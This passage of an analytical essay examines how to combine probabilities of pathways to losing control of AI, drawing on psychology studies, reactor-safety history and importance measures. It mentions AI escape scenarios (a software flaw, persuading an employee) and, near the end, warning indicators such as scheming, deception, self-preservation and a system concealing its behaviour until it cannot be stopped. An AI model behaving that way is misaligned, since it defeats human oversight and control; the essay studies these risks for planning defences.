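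A conditional score would leave out that factor. With the central values, the six consequences then add up to 14.1, above the scale's maximum of 10. The sum can exceed 10 because several consequences may occur together and the method adds their severities. Multiplying 14.1 by 12.8% gives 1.8, close to the published figure.

The uncertainty does not fit the stated formula either. The score's 90% interval, from 1.75 to 1.96, is proportionally about half as wide as the interval for losing control. Multiplying the probability of losing control by another independent uncertain quantity should have made the interval proportionally wider. The simulation may have used a fixed value for that probability at this step.

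The published inputs are far less reassuring than the score. All six consequences have a severity of at least 7, and if they were independent, at least one would occur after about 85% of losses of control.

The 12.8% also includes losses of control from which people might recover, so it is not the probability of a point of no return. Two of the consequences are closer to points of no return. Given a loss of control, the permanent adoption of non-human values has a 39% chance (5.0% overall), and human marginalisation, disempowerment or extinction has a 23% chance (2.9% overall). If one accepts the inputs, the chance of at least one of them is between 5.0% and 7.9%.

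### A framework without numbers

Sienicki and Sienicki declined to make such a calculation. They describe separate risk scores for autonomous misalignment, misuse, organisational failure and competitive deployment, but leave the function that would combine the scores as a placeholder. They write that the four pathways are neither mutually exclusive nor assumed to be independent. Competition may weaken safeguards, for example, and misuse may involve systems that act on their own.

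To fill in the placeholder, an analyst would first have to give the four scores compatible definitions and model how the pathways overlap. Turning the scores into a probability would take another model, supported by evidence. The bowtie model does produce a probability, but it assumes that the pathways hardly overlap.

Sienicki and Sienicki avoid false precision by not giving numbers, but this also makes their framework hard to test or use, because it is equally compatible with a total of 1% and a total of 50%. Carlsmith's six figures may be wrong, but a critic can dispute the 40% for hard alignment and calculate how much the total changes.

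## Why the most likely scenario does not measure the risk

The total risk is the probability that people cross a point of no return by any pathway, and ranking the pathways by likelihood does not give that probability. People who argue about AI risk rarely combine the probabilities of different pathways. More often, one side describes the scenario it finds most convincing, the other side finds a flaw in it, and both treat the result as settling how large the whole risk is.

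### What refuting the favourite scenario leaves behind

In the five-pathway example, pathway E is the most likely, at 8%, while the combined probability of all five is 22.7%. If a critic proved that E could not happen, the other four would still have a combined probability of 16.0%, so about 70% of the risk would remain.

Even if a crossing were certain, E would probably not be its cause. If each pathway has a constant hazard rate, E causes about 32% of crossings.

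The top figure can also stay the same while the total rises. Suppose new safeguards halve the probability of E to 4%, but growing competition adds two percentage points to each of the other pathways. The most likely pathway is now D, at 8%. Someone who tracked only the top figure would see no change, although the total has risen to 25.9%.

A refutation can reduce the estimated risk more if it applies to several pathways at once. In the earlier example of hard and easy alignment, the total for five pathways was 38.4%. If a critic showed that one of them was impossible for reasons unrelated to alignment, the total would fall to 33.4%. If the critic showed that alignment was easy, it would fall to 9.6%. To draw a conclusion about the whole risk, a critic of one scenario therefore has to show that the flaw is in a step the other pathways also need.

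### How dividing the list changes the ranking

Suppose an analyst splits pathway E into two scenarios, one in which the AI system escapes through a software flaw and one in which it persuades an employee to release it. Each has a 4% chance, and they cannot both happen. Another analyst keeps E whole but treats B and C as a single pathway because both begin with the same kind of company. The analysts disagree about which scenario is most likely even though they agree about every event.

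| How the analyst divides the list | Top entry | Its probability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five pathways | E | 8% | 22.7% |
| E split into halves | D | 6% | 22.7% |
| B and C merged | B or C | 8.8% | 22.7% |

The total stays the same as long as the analyst adds the two halves of E before using the product formula. Treating the halves as independent would give 22.6%, a small error here.

Any scenario becomes improbable when described in enough detail. The chance that a particular company's system escapes in a particular month by a particular trick is close to zero, even if the broader pathway has an 8% chance. A critic can correctly call such a story very unlikely, but the same is true of every other story told in that much detail, including those in which people keep control.

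The survey by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett shows the same effect in real answers. None of its three scenarios about misaligned AI had a median above 12.5%, but the median respondent gave the three a combined 50%. Misaligned AI would probably have come first by a wide margin if the questionnaire had listed it as a single entry.

Ranking scenarios is still useful when they are divided to match a decision, such as which safeguard to pay for. There only needs to be a reason for dividing them that way.

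### Judging a whole by its parts

Most people who read about several dangers form an impression of the total risk rather than calculating it, and psychologists have found that such impressions go wrong in predictable ways. Maya Bar-Hillel tested this in *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973) by asking people to choose between a gamble that depended on a single event and one that depended on a series of events.

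In one choice, people could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag that was 50% red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. Most people preferred the second bet, although its chance of winning was 0.9⁷, or 48%. In another choice, people could take the same 50% bet or bet on drawing red at least once in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red. Most people preferred the 50% bet, although the other had a 52% chance of winning.

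People overrated the conjunctive event and underrated the disjunctive one. The probabilities differed by only two percentage points in each case, so these choices show the direction of the error but give little indication of its size.

A common explanation is anchoring, in which people start from a number in front of them, here 90% or 10%, and do not move far enough away from it. In another experiment, high-school students had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers 1 to 8. The median answer was 512 for those who saw the numbers in ascending order and 2,250 for those who saw them in descending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Someone who reads that five pathways have chances of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8% may likewise settle on a total not far above 8%.

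Detail can also make a single scenario more convincing. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked professional forecasters about events in the following year (*Extensional vs. Intuitive Reasoning*, 1983). One group gave an average estimate of 0.14% for the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Another group gave an average estimate of 0.47% for the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations, although this longer story cannot be more likely than the suspension alone. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension, which apparently made it seem more probable to them.

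These results are compatible with the complaint about the multiple stage fallacy, which concerns people who estimate a probability for each stage and then multiply. Bar-Hillel's participants and the forecasters judged the whole chain at once. People can therefore overestimate a chain's probability when they judge it as a single story and underestimate it when they multiply their estimates for each stage.

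Familiarity and vividness also affect which danger people put first. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978), students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, judged the frequency of 41 causes of death. They tended to overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones. They also judged some causes to be more frequent than others that were equally common. If people judge pathways to a loss of control in the same way, they will underestimate the gap between the most and least likely pathways, and may also rank them in the wrong order.

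### Pathways missing from the list

A total can include only what the analyst has thought of. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested whether people notice when a list of causes is incomplete, using a fault tree for a car that fails to start. The full version had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, mischief or vandalism, and all other problems. Participants imagined 100 such failures and divided them among the branches.

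Another group saw the tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief, so those cases now belonged under "all other problems". People who saw the full tree had given that branch 7.8%, or 46.8% when combined with the three missing branches. The group with the shorter tree gave it 14.0%, which means they moved only about a sixth of the missing cases there and spread the rest over the branches they could see.

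Fischhoff and colleagues ran a similar test with car mechanics. The mechanics did better, but they still raised their estimate for the last branch by only about half as much as they should have. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment: Experts vs Laymen* also found that people who knew more about a subject were more accurate and less biased, but still didn't adjust fully for the omitted branches.

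Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tried to distinguish between three possible reasons why people underestimate the likelihood of causes left out of a fault tree. People might not think of the missing causes, they might be unsure what "all other" includes, or they might trust the tree to contain everything important. The distinction matters because asking an expert to think harder about other pathways helps only with the causes that come to mind.

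In the car experiment, the answers had to add up to 100%, so any probability people failed to give to the missing causes went to the visible ones. Estimates for pathways to a loss of control don't have to add up to 100%, so leaving some out lowers the total. If the analyst leaves out A and B from the five-pathway example and estimates the other three correctly, the total falls from 22.7% to 17.8%, and the analyst can't tell from the remaining figures that anything is missing.

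### Why a longer list can raise the estimate

Analysts can try to correct for missing pathways by writing a more detailed list, but the list itself changes how likely people think an event is. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that this happens because people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities.

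In the theory, each description has a certain amount of "support", meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is

support for A / (support for A + support for B)

"Unpacking" a description means listing cases that it covers. This generally increases its support, because the list reminds people of cases they had forgotten or makes known cases more prominent. But the support for the whole is no greater than the sum of the separate supports for its parts.

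Suppose "people lose control of AI" has a support of 1 and "people keep control" has a support of 9. The judged probability of losing control is 10%. If someone lists three ways to lose control and their combined support is 1.8, that probability rises to 1.8 / 10.8, or 16.7%. If someone instead lists ways to keep control, and the support for that side rises from 9 to 13, the judged probability of losing control falls to 1 / 14, or 7.1%. In both cases the judged probability changes even though nobody has learned anything new about AI.

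In one experiment, people estimated a 58% chance that an American's death is due to natural causes. Others estimated the causes separately and gave 18% for cancer, 22% for a heart attack and 33% for other natural causes, which add up to 73%.

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found the effect among doctors. They gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford the case of a 22-year-old woman with pain in her lower right abdomen, and told them she had only one condition. Half the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease.

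| | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|
| Gastroenteritis | 31% | 16% |
| Everything except gastroenteritis and ectopic pregnancy | 50% | 69% |

The second row covers the same conditions in both columns. Gastroenteritis looked almost twice as likely when its competitors had no names.

In another test, 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv read about a 67-year-old man who had had a heart attack, and each estimated the chance of one of four outcomes. Their average estimates were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for dying later within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living more than ten years. Only one of these can happen, but the averages add up to 164%. When Redelmeier and colleagues used just two outcomes, dying in hospital or surviving the stay, two groups of medical students gave averages of 21% and 78%, which add up to 99%. The doctors' error therefore came from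 splitting the alternatives into several named outcomes.

Tversky and Koehler tested whether people give high estimates simply because they assume that anything an experimenter asks about must be fairly likely. Participants took the last digit of their telephone number and estimated the percentage of couples with that many children. The participants knew the number was random, but the average estimates for the ten possible digits still added up to more than 100%.

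The study that comes closest to the case of several pathways involved 32 men with experience planning searches for missing people. Those who first considered five ways a missing person could have left the search area gave a higher probability that the person was outside it. Since the five ways were possible whether or not the planners considered them, the higher estimates may have corrected an oversight, or they may have overestimated the probability. The result doesn't show which.

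A longer list also has a limited effect. *Fault Trees* reported that adding detail to a whole tree, or to some of its branches, changed judgements only a little, although people judged a single branch more important when it was presented as two. Later experiments found that listing unlikely examples can even lower the estimate for the whole. *Support Theory* describes the excess as smaller when people judge frequencies instead of probabilities, so asking how many of 1,000 worlds would cross a point of no return by a given pathway may give better answers than asking for the pathway's probability.

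### When both errors occur together

Omitted pathways make a total too low, and detailed lists can make it too high. An analyst can easily make both mistakes at once. Suppose the analyst omits A and B from the five-pathway example but overestimates each of the others by half, giving 7.5% for C, 9% for D and 12% for E. The total is 25.9%, fairly close to the correct 22.7%. If a colleague then points out A and B and the analyst overestimates them by half as well, the total rises to 32.5%, which is further from the correct figure even though the list is now complete.

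A physician in Tel Aviv who had to estimate the probabilities of all four outcomes would have noticed the error, because only one of the four could happen. Probability estimates for pathways to a loss of control can't be checked this way.

Redelmeier and colleagues recommend listing the alternatives to the possibility being judged and describing them all in similar detail. For AI, that would mean describing how people detect trouble, contain it or avoid it in as much detail as how they fail. They had no simple method for eliminating the effect, but an analyst can ask one group to estimate the total directly and another to build it up from pathways. The size of the difference between the results would show how much the estimate depends on the list of pathways.

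### The worst credible accident in reactor safety

Reactor regulators began with a single accident scenario and only later combined many. In the 1950s and 1960s, the US Atomic Energy Commission judged a proposed reactor's safety largely by its "maximum credible accident", the worst accident its experts considered believable. For the water-cooled reactors that became standard, this was usually a sudden, complete break in the largest pipe carrying cooling water. Designers had to show that emergency systems could keep the core cool and that the building would contain the radioactive material.

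The rule was reasonable because operating experience was too limited to estimate the probabilities of rare accidents, and a plant that could handle the worst break could presumably handle a smaller one. But the experts had chosen the scenario for its severity, so they could learn little from it about how likely a core was to melt.

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to calculate how likely a reactor's core was to melt. His team studied two American plants. They used event trees to trace what could follow an initial fault as each safeguard worked or failed, and fault trees to estimate how often each safeguard would fail. Adding the probabilities of all the sequences that led to a melted core gave about a 1 in 20,000 chance per reactor per year. With 100 reactors in operation, that would be about a 1 in 200 chance each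 year of at least one melted core.

The large pipe break turned out to contribute little. Small leaks mattered more at one plant, and transients mattered more at the other. A transient is a disturbance in normal operation, such as the loss of a pump, that requires the reactor to shut down. The study estimated about one large break per 10,000 reactor-years and about one leak of the smallest class per 1,000. If the emergency cooling failed 1% of the time after either, small leaks would cause ten times as many core meltdowns. Transients are even more common, at several per reactor each year.

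In September 1978, a committee under the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over reactor regulation. The committee supported the general method and wanted regulators to use it more. It could not tell whether the calculated probability of a melted core was too high or too low, but was certain that the study had understated the uncertainty. It blamed poor data, weak statistics and inconsistency in how the study carried uncertainty through the calculation. It also noted that nobody can prove that a set of event trees and fault trees is complete. In January 1979, the Commission said it no longer considered the study's overall risk figure reliable.

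The Lewis committee had also complained that researchers and regulators still gave too little attention to small leaks, transients and human error. Six months after its report, on 28 March 1979, all three occurred together at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down as designed, and a relief valve opened to reduce the pressure but then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only the signal sent to the valve, so the valve appeared to have closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators misread the situation and cut back the flow. About half the core melted, although little radioactive material escaped from the plant.

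The presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, criticised the focus on large pipe breaks. A large break develops so fast that automatic equipment has to deal with it, whereas a small leak develops slowly, so much depends on what the operators do. The assumption that preparing for the worst accident also covers lesser ones failed because a small leak requires a different response.

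A relief valve had already stuck open in a similar way at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977. The operators there also cut back the emergency flow, but the reactor was running at low power and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes.

Three Mile Island supported the study's finding about which kinds of accident mattered, but gave less support to its estimate of the total probability of a melted core. American commercial reactors had by then run for roughly 400 reactor-years. At the study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, the chance of a melted core in that time would have been about 2%. One accident cannot establish the true rate, and the study had not analysed a plant of Three Mile Island's design, but the accident was another reason to share the Lewis committee's doubts about the estimate. Trying to calculate a total had been valuable mainly because it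 made the analysts examine sequences they could ignore when they considered only the worst credible accident.

According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), someone calculated early in the Apollo project how likely a crew was to reach the Moon and return safely. The probability was unacceptably low, and the result discouraged NASA from making more calculations of this kind until after the Challenger accident in 1986. In the meantime, NASA relied on failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers record how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. This method can reveal many individual dangers, but it does not measure how likely a mission is to suffer at least one of them.

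The nuclear industry continued to add up accident sequences, but its methods still need checking. *Can We Trust PSA?* notes that the industry relies almost exclusively on fault trees and event trees for probabilistic safety assessment (PSA). Most of the software turns each accident sequence into a list of minimal cut sets and calculates probabilities from those. The article found that this method gives wrong results in a significant proportion of cases, so an analyst can identify the right sequences and still combine them incorrectly.

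### What single scenarios are good for

Writing out a scenario step by step can test whether a mechanism makes sense, because a single impossible step makes the scenario fail. The writer has to explain where a misaligned system gets its computers, why nobody switches it off, and when people lose their last effective response. If every step is possible, such a loss of control can happen, but the probability of that scenario may still be tiny.

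Failing to think of a convincing scenario is weak evidence of safety. People often judge the risk of an expedition by imagining difficulties it could not cope with. A few vivid difficulties can make the journey seem extremely dangerous even if they are improbable, while dangers that nobody imagines do not affect the judgement. Similarly, how clearly someone can picture AI defeating humanity may depend mostly on their imagination.

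Planners need scenarios because a probability alone doesn't give them enough detail to rehearse a response. An emergency team has to know which alarm will sound, who can authorise a shutdown, and how long it will take to reach the people who run the computers. A detailed scenario gives definite answers, which the team can compare with the time available. The most likely scenario isn't always the best one to rehearse, because a rarer one may require a faster decision or equipment that nobody has bought.

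Three Mile Island shows both the value and the limits of such planning. The plant had emergency pumps, required in case a large pipe broke, that could have prevented the damage if the operators had left them running. But the operators had not practiced handling a slow leak with misleading instruments. Training on a second scenario could have given them that practice, even without a reliable estimate of how often such leaks would occur.

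Scenarios also help explain a risk to people who do not work on it. "A 22.7% chance of crossing a point of no return" means little until someone describes how a crossing could happen. But the betting experiments suggest that people who hear only one scenario may find it too convincing and still underestimate the total risk. Giving the scenario's probability alongside the total makes the two harder to confuse.

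## Which pathway to block first

A planner who cannot work on every pathway at once needs to know how much blocking each one would lower the total risk. Blocking one independent pathway lowers the total by a little less than that pathway's probability, because some of the worlds spared by the block would still cross a point of no return through another pathway.

### The benefit of closing one pathway

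Let p be the probability of the pathway that people might close, and let S be the chance that none of the others crosses. The total is 1 − (1 − p) × S while the pathway is open and 1 − S once it is closed. Subtracting the second from the first gives

benefit = p × S

For the five-pathway example, with a total of 22.7%, the formula gives these results:

| Pathway closed | Its probability | Chance that no other pathway crosses | Benefit in percentage points | New total |
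|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 78.9% | 1.6 | 21.1% |
| B | 4% | 80.5% | 3.2 | 19.5% |
| C | 5% | 81.4% | 4.1 | 18.6% |
| D | 6% | 82.2% | 4.9 | 17.8% |
| E | 8% | 84.0% | 6.7 | 16.0% |

The benefits of closing each pathway alone add up to 20.5 points instead of 22.7, because in 2.2% of worlds at least two pathways would cross their points of no return, and closing only one would not be enough.

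Closing the most likely pathway always helps most if the pathways are independent and people can close any of them completely. In this example, E is four times as likely as A, and closing it does 4.3 times as much good. The gap between these two ratios widens when the risks are large, as Ord discusses in *The Precipice*. Independent risks of 90% and 10% give a total risk of 91%. Removing the larger risk cuts the total by 81 points, to 10%, while removing the smaller cuts it by only one point, to 90%. The larger risk is nine times as likely, but removing it does 81 times as much good, because removing the smaller risk doesn't help in the 90% of cases where the larger one would still cause a catastrophe.

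Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, tested whether people take this into account. In the first experiment, 783 Americans divided an imaginary $100 million among projects against three independent disasters. They knew the probability of each disaster and how far the whole budget would reduce it. The best strategy favours risks that people are unlikely to survive and that money can greatly reduce. Participants spread the money too evenly. They responded fairly well to what money could achieve, but gave too little to the disasters they were least likely to survive. In a second experiment, the researchers told some participants by what factor the full budget would multiply the chance of avoiding each disaster, but this did not improve the allocations.

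The mistake had a large effect in these experiments because the disasters were often very likely. In an online discussion of the paper, Elga agreed that the effect is modest when people have a better than 90% chance of surviving each risk. In the five-pathway example, taking one percentage point off E lowers the total by 0.84 points, while taking one off A lowers it by 0.79. A planner could ignore that difference because the uncertainty in the estimates is much larger.

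### Measures that act on a shared condition

A measure that halved the probability of each of the five pathways would reduce the total to 11.9%, a reduction of 10.8 percentage points, compared with 6.7 for closing E. Even cutting each probability by a third would be slightly better than closing E, with a total of 15.6%.

These figures assume that a single measure could weaken all five pathways equally, and that the pathways would remain independent. The first assumption is hard to meet. Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes preparing to contain AI systems that have escaped human control and making infrastructure and institutions more resilient. Being able to isolate a data centre quickly could help against both a takeover and a careless deployment. It would do little against gradual disempowerment, in which nobody wants to switch the systems off, and it might not stop a group seizing power, because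 that group might control the switch.

A measure that affects only some pathways can still reduce the total more than closing the top pathway. If it halved only C, D and E, the total would be 14.6%. If it halved only D and E, the total would be 16.8%, slightly higher than if E were closed completely.

The total also depends on how the probabilities are halved. A treaty might have an even chance of blocking all five pathways or collapsing and blocking none. Each pathway's probability would halve, but the total would be 11.4% instead of 11.9%, because the treaty's collapse would be a common cause of every remaining crossing. Although this total is slightly lower, planners would want a second measure that still worked if the treaty collapsed.

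### Two importance measures from reactor safety

Reactor engineers have long needed to decide which of thousands of parts deserve the most attention. They use "importance measures", which summarise how much each part matters to the failure of the whole system. Rausand, in *System Reliability Theory*, warns that the literature does not always define these measures consistently.

The Birnbaum measure compares the system with and without a particular failure. *BDDs Strike Back* (2022), a paper on calculating fault trees, gives the definition as

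Birnbaum importance = P(system fails, given that the part fails) − P(system fails, given that it does not)

The total risk is 100% if pathway E crosses and 16.0%, from the other four pathways, if it does not. E's Birnbaum importance is the difference, 0.84, and the same calculation gives 0.79 for A. For independent pathways, Birnbaum importance equals S in the benefit formula, so the benefit of closing a pathway is its probability multiplied by its Birnbaum importance.

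The Fussell–Vesely measure is the probability that a given part contributed to a failure that has already happened, as *On the Formalization of Importance Measures using HOL Theorem Proving* (2019) explains. PTC's *Fussell-Vesely Importance Measure* calculates it by dividing the probability that at least one minimal cut set containing the part occurs by the probability that the system fails. Each pathway in the example is its own cut set, so E scores 8 / 22.7, or 35%, and A scores 9%. The five scores total 110% because two pathways can contribute to the same loss. Closing E would save only about 30% of the lost worlds, since in some of them another pathway would cross too.

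For single pathways, Fussell–Vesely gives the same ranking as probability, and Birnbaum gives them nearly equal scores. The measures are more useful inside a fault tree. The water system described earlier fails if its valve fails or if both of its pumps fail, and its total probability of failure is 1.99%.

| | Valve | One pump |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the part fails | 1% | 10% |
| Birnbaum importance | 0.99 | 0.10 |
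| Fussell–Vesely importance | 50% | 50% |
| System failure if the part's chance falls by one percentage point | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| System failure if the part's chance is half as large | 1.5% | 1.5% |

PTC's *Reliability Importance Analysis* recommends Birnbaum when the same effort would take the same number of percentage points off any part's chance of failing. In that case, the engineer should start with the valve. If the same effort would instead halve any part's chance of failing, Fussell–Vesely is a better guide, and the valve and the pump are equally good places to start. The second assumption is more realistic here, because taking a whole percentage point off the valve's chance of failing would require a valve that never fails.

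A safeguard that seldom fails may add little to the present risk and still be dangerous to lose. *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), defines separate measures for these two concerns. "Risk reduction worth" helps choose improvements, while "risk achievement worth" helps identify the features that keep the risk at its present level. The water system's chance of failure would rise from 1.99% to 10.9% if a pump were certain to fail, and to 100% if the valve were. An AI developer could use the same reasoning before dismissing the staff who know how to shut its systems down by hand.

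Importance measures can also mislead. *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), by the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, points out that engineers usually score parts one at a time, although a group of parts can be significant even when no single part is. Gaps in the underlying risk model distort the scores, and the cut-offs for calling a part important are partly arbitrary. The committee preferred to calculate how each option would change the overall frequency of core damage, where possible. For existential risks, Elga and colleagues similarly suggest showing decision-makers several complete budgets, each with its effect on total risk, instead of asking them to compare projects one by one.

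### What ranking by probability leaves out

Suppose a planner has enough money for one of two projects. One would cut E from 8% to 6%, lowering the total to 21.0%. The other would cut C from 5% to 1%, lowering the total to 19.5%. C should therefore come first, even though E is more likely. A cheaper project could be better than either if it left money for something else.

Ord proposed that when nobody knows which risks are easier to reduce, the world should divide its resources in proportion to each risk's share of the total risk. E would then get 32% of the budget and A 8%. *A Critique of The Precipice* objects that Ord gave no proof, and that the rule's apparent original source stated it only as a conjecture. The rule does follow, approximately, if the risks are small and each doubling of spending on a risk removes the same share of it. If returns never diminished, the best plan for small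 risks would usually be to spend everything on the project with the highest return. The critique also argues that some risks visibly differ in how easy they are to reduce. It contrasts engineered pandemics, where much of the remaining work is concrete engineering and regulation, with unaligned AI, where people disagree about how the problem would unfold.

Timing can also reverse a ranking. If a safeguard against E takes ten years to build, and half of E's risk falls within those ten years, the safeguard would save about 3.4 points, less than the 4.9 saved by closing D immediately. But work on a distant threshold may still need to start early, because research and institutions can take decades to build. The critique quotes Ord as writing that "early action is higher leverage, but more easily wasted". He recommended that people who act far in advance concentrate on knowledge and capacity, which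 remain useful even if those people have misunderstood the threat.

Blocking one pathway can also make another more likely, as when better alignment prevents a takeover but helps a group that wants to seize power. Suppose blocking E in this way doubled D from 6% to 12%. The total risk would fall only to 21.3%, and most of the benefit of blocking E would be lost. If D rose above 13.5%, blocking E would increase the total risk.

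The critique describes two hypothetical people who disagree about which risk to work on first. One chooses AI because its probability is highest and it may give no warning. The other chooses nuclear war because it could happen sooner and could leave humanity more vulnerable to other dangers. According to the critique, Ord offered no clear way to combine such considerations, so people can stress whichever one supports the conclusion they already hold. Calculating the total risk under each plan settles part of this dispute. The calculation includes the chance of an early war in the hazard rate for the next few years, and includes the vulnerability left by such a war as higher later rates for other pathways. The two people would still disagree about the numbers, but they would no longer need to weigh "soonness" against "probability" as separate considerations.

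Even the total leaves out some things that matter. *Total existential risk*, an encyclopedia entry on an effective altruism forum, explains that comparing risks by their share of the total assumes they would all be about equally bad. It also notes Ord's point that a technology can raise the risk while bringing humanity closer to its potential. A permanent ban on advanced AI might lower the total more than any safeguard, but the calculation would not include the benefits people gave up.

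### Safety margins for an unknown threshold

Planners also have to decide when to act without knowing where the threshold is. Suppose society passes a point of no return once AI makes a certain share of the important decisions in government and business, and experts think that share could be anything from 40% to 80%, with every value equally likely. Their best single estimate is 60%, but if automation stops there, there is a 50% chance it has already gone too far. To keep that chance down to 10%, automation has to stop at 44%. If the share rises by three percentage points a year and a new law takes two years to take effect, the government has to pass the law by the time the share reaches 38%.

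The margin therefore has to cover both uncertainty about the threshold and change during the response. Planned fuel reserves in aviation have a similar purpose, but a pilot can check the fuel gauge after landing. A society that stopped at 44% would never find out whether the threshold had been at 45% or 79%, so nobody could disprove critics who said the margin had been unnecessary.

If the true threshold were 79%, leaving a safety margin by stopping at 44% would give up many safe uses of AI. Monitoring creates the same trade-off. Suppose there is a real emergency in one month out of 1,000, and an alarm detects 90% of real emergencies but also goes off in 5% of quiet months. There would be more than 50 false alarms for every true one, so the chance that any given alarm was real would be only 1.8%. Responding to every alarm would still be worthwhile on average if the response always worked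 and caused a hundredth of the losses the disaster would. But after 50 false alarms, operators might start ignoring them, and companies might refuse to pay for another shutdown.

One way to reduce this burden is to start with a mild response and escalate only if the evidence gets stronger. The first alarm could trigger closer inspection, the next could restrict what the system may access, and only the last could trigger a full shutdown. Each step must still leave enough time for the next one.

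Requiring more evidence before escalating can delay a response until it is too late, or prevent it. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes eight criteria for officials to consider in sequence, and stresses that escalation has to come early enough for countries to contain the incident together. If real emergencies had to pass eight independent tests that each let through 95% of them, about a third would never trigger a response.

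### Warning levels for loss of control

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. It distinguishes an "indicator", a kind of behaviour that could signal a coming loss of control, from an "indication", documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred. The seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goals that go wrong in new situations, and gradual drift in a system's behaviour. The warning level depends on where the indications appear and how serious they are.

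| Level | What people observe |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators in research, testing or use |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in use, with a consistent pattern across different settings |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
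| 5 | Basic control mechanisms have failed, corrections do not work, and large-scale harm is hard to contain |

In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma explained that Levels 3 and 4 differ in whether people can still reverse the situation. They can intervene and correct course at Level 3, but may start to lose that ability at Level 4. Anyone using the scale should have a strong response ready by Level 3, because a government that waited for the measurable harm listed under Level 4 might already be too late.

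Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that all seven indicators have appeared across experiments, academic research and systems in use. By their definitions, that puts the world above Level 1. They leave concrete measures to reduce the risk to later publications, so officials can use the scale to see that the danger has grown, but not to decide what to do about it.

The definition of Level 4 in their executive summary also has the same ambiguity as one of the gates in Barrett and Baum's fault tree, because it lists four signs without specifying whether one is enough or all four are necessary. If one is enough, a minor incident that caused some measurable harm could set off a false alarm. If all four are necessary, a system that successfully concealed its behaviour might never trigger the warning.

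The scale works best for dangers that build up through visible incidents. A capable system might behave well in every test and deployment until it could no longer be stopped, and the level would stay low throughout. The indicators concern misbehaviour by AI systems, so they could also miss a group that used obedient AI to seize power. For that pathway, officials would need to watch other things, such as how many people must still agree before an army can act.
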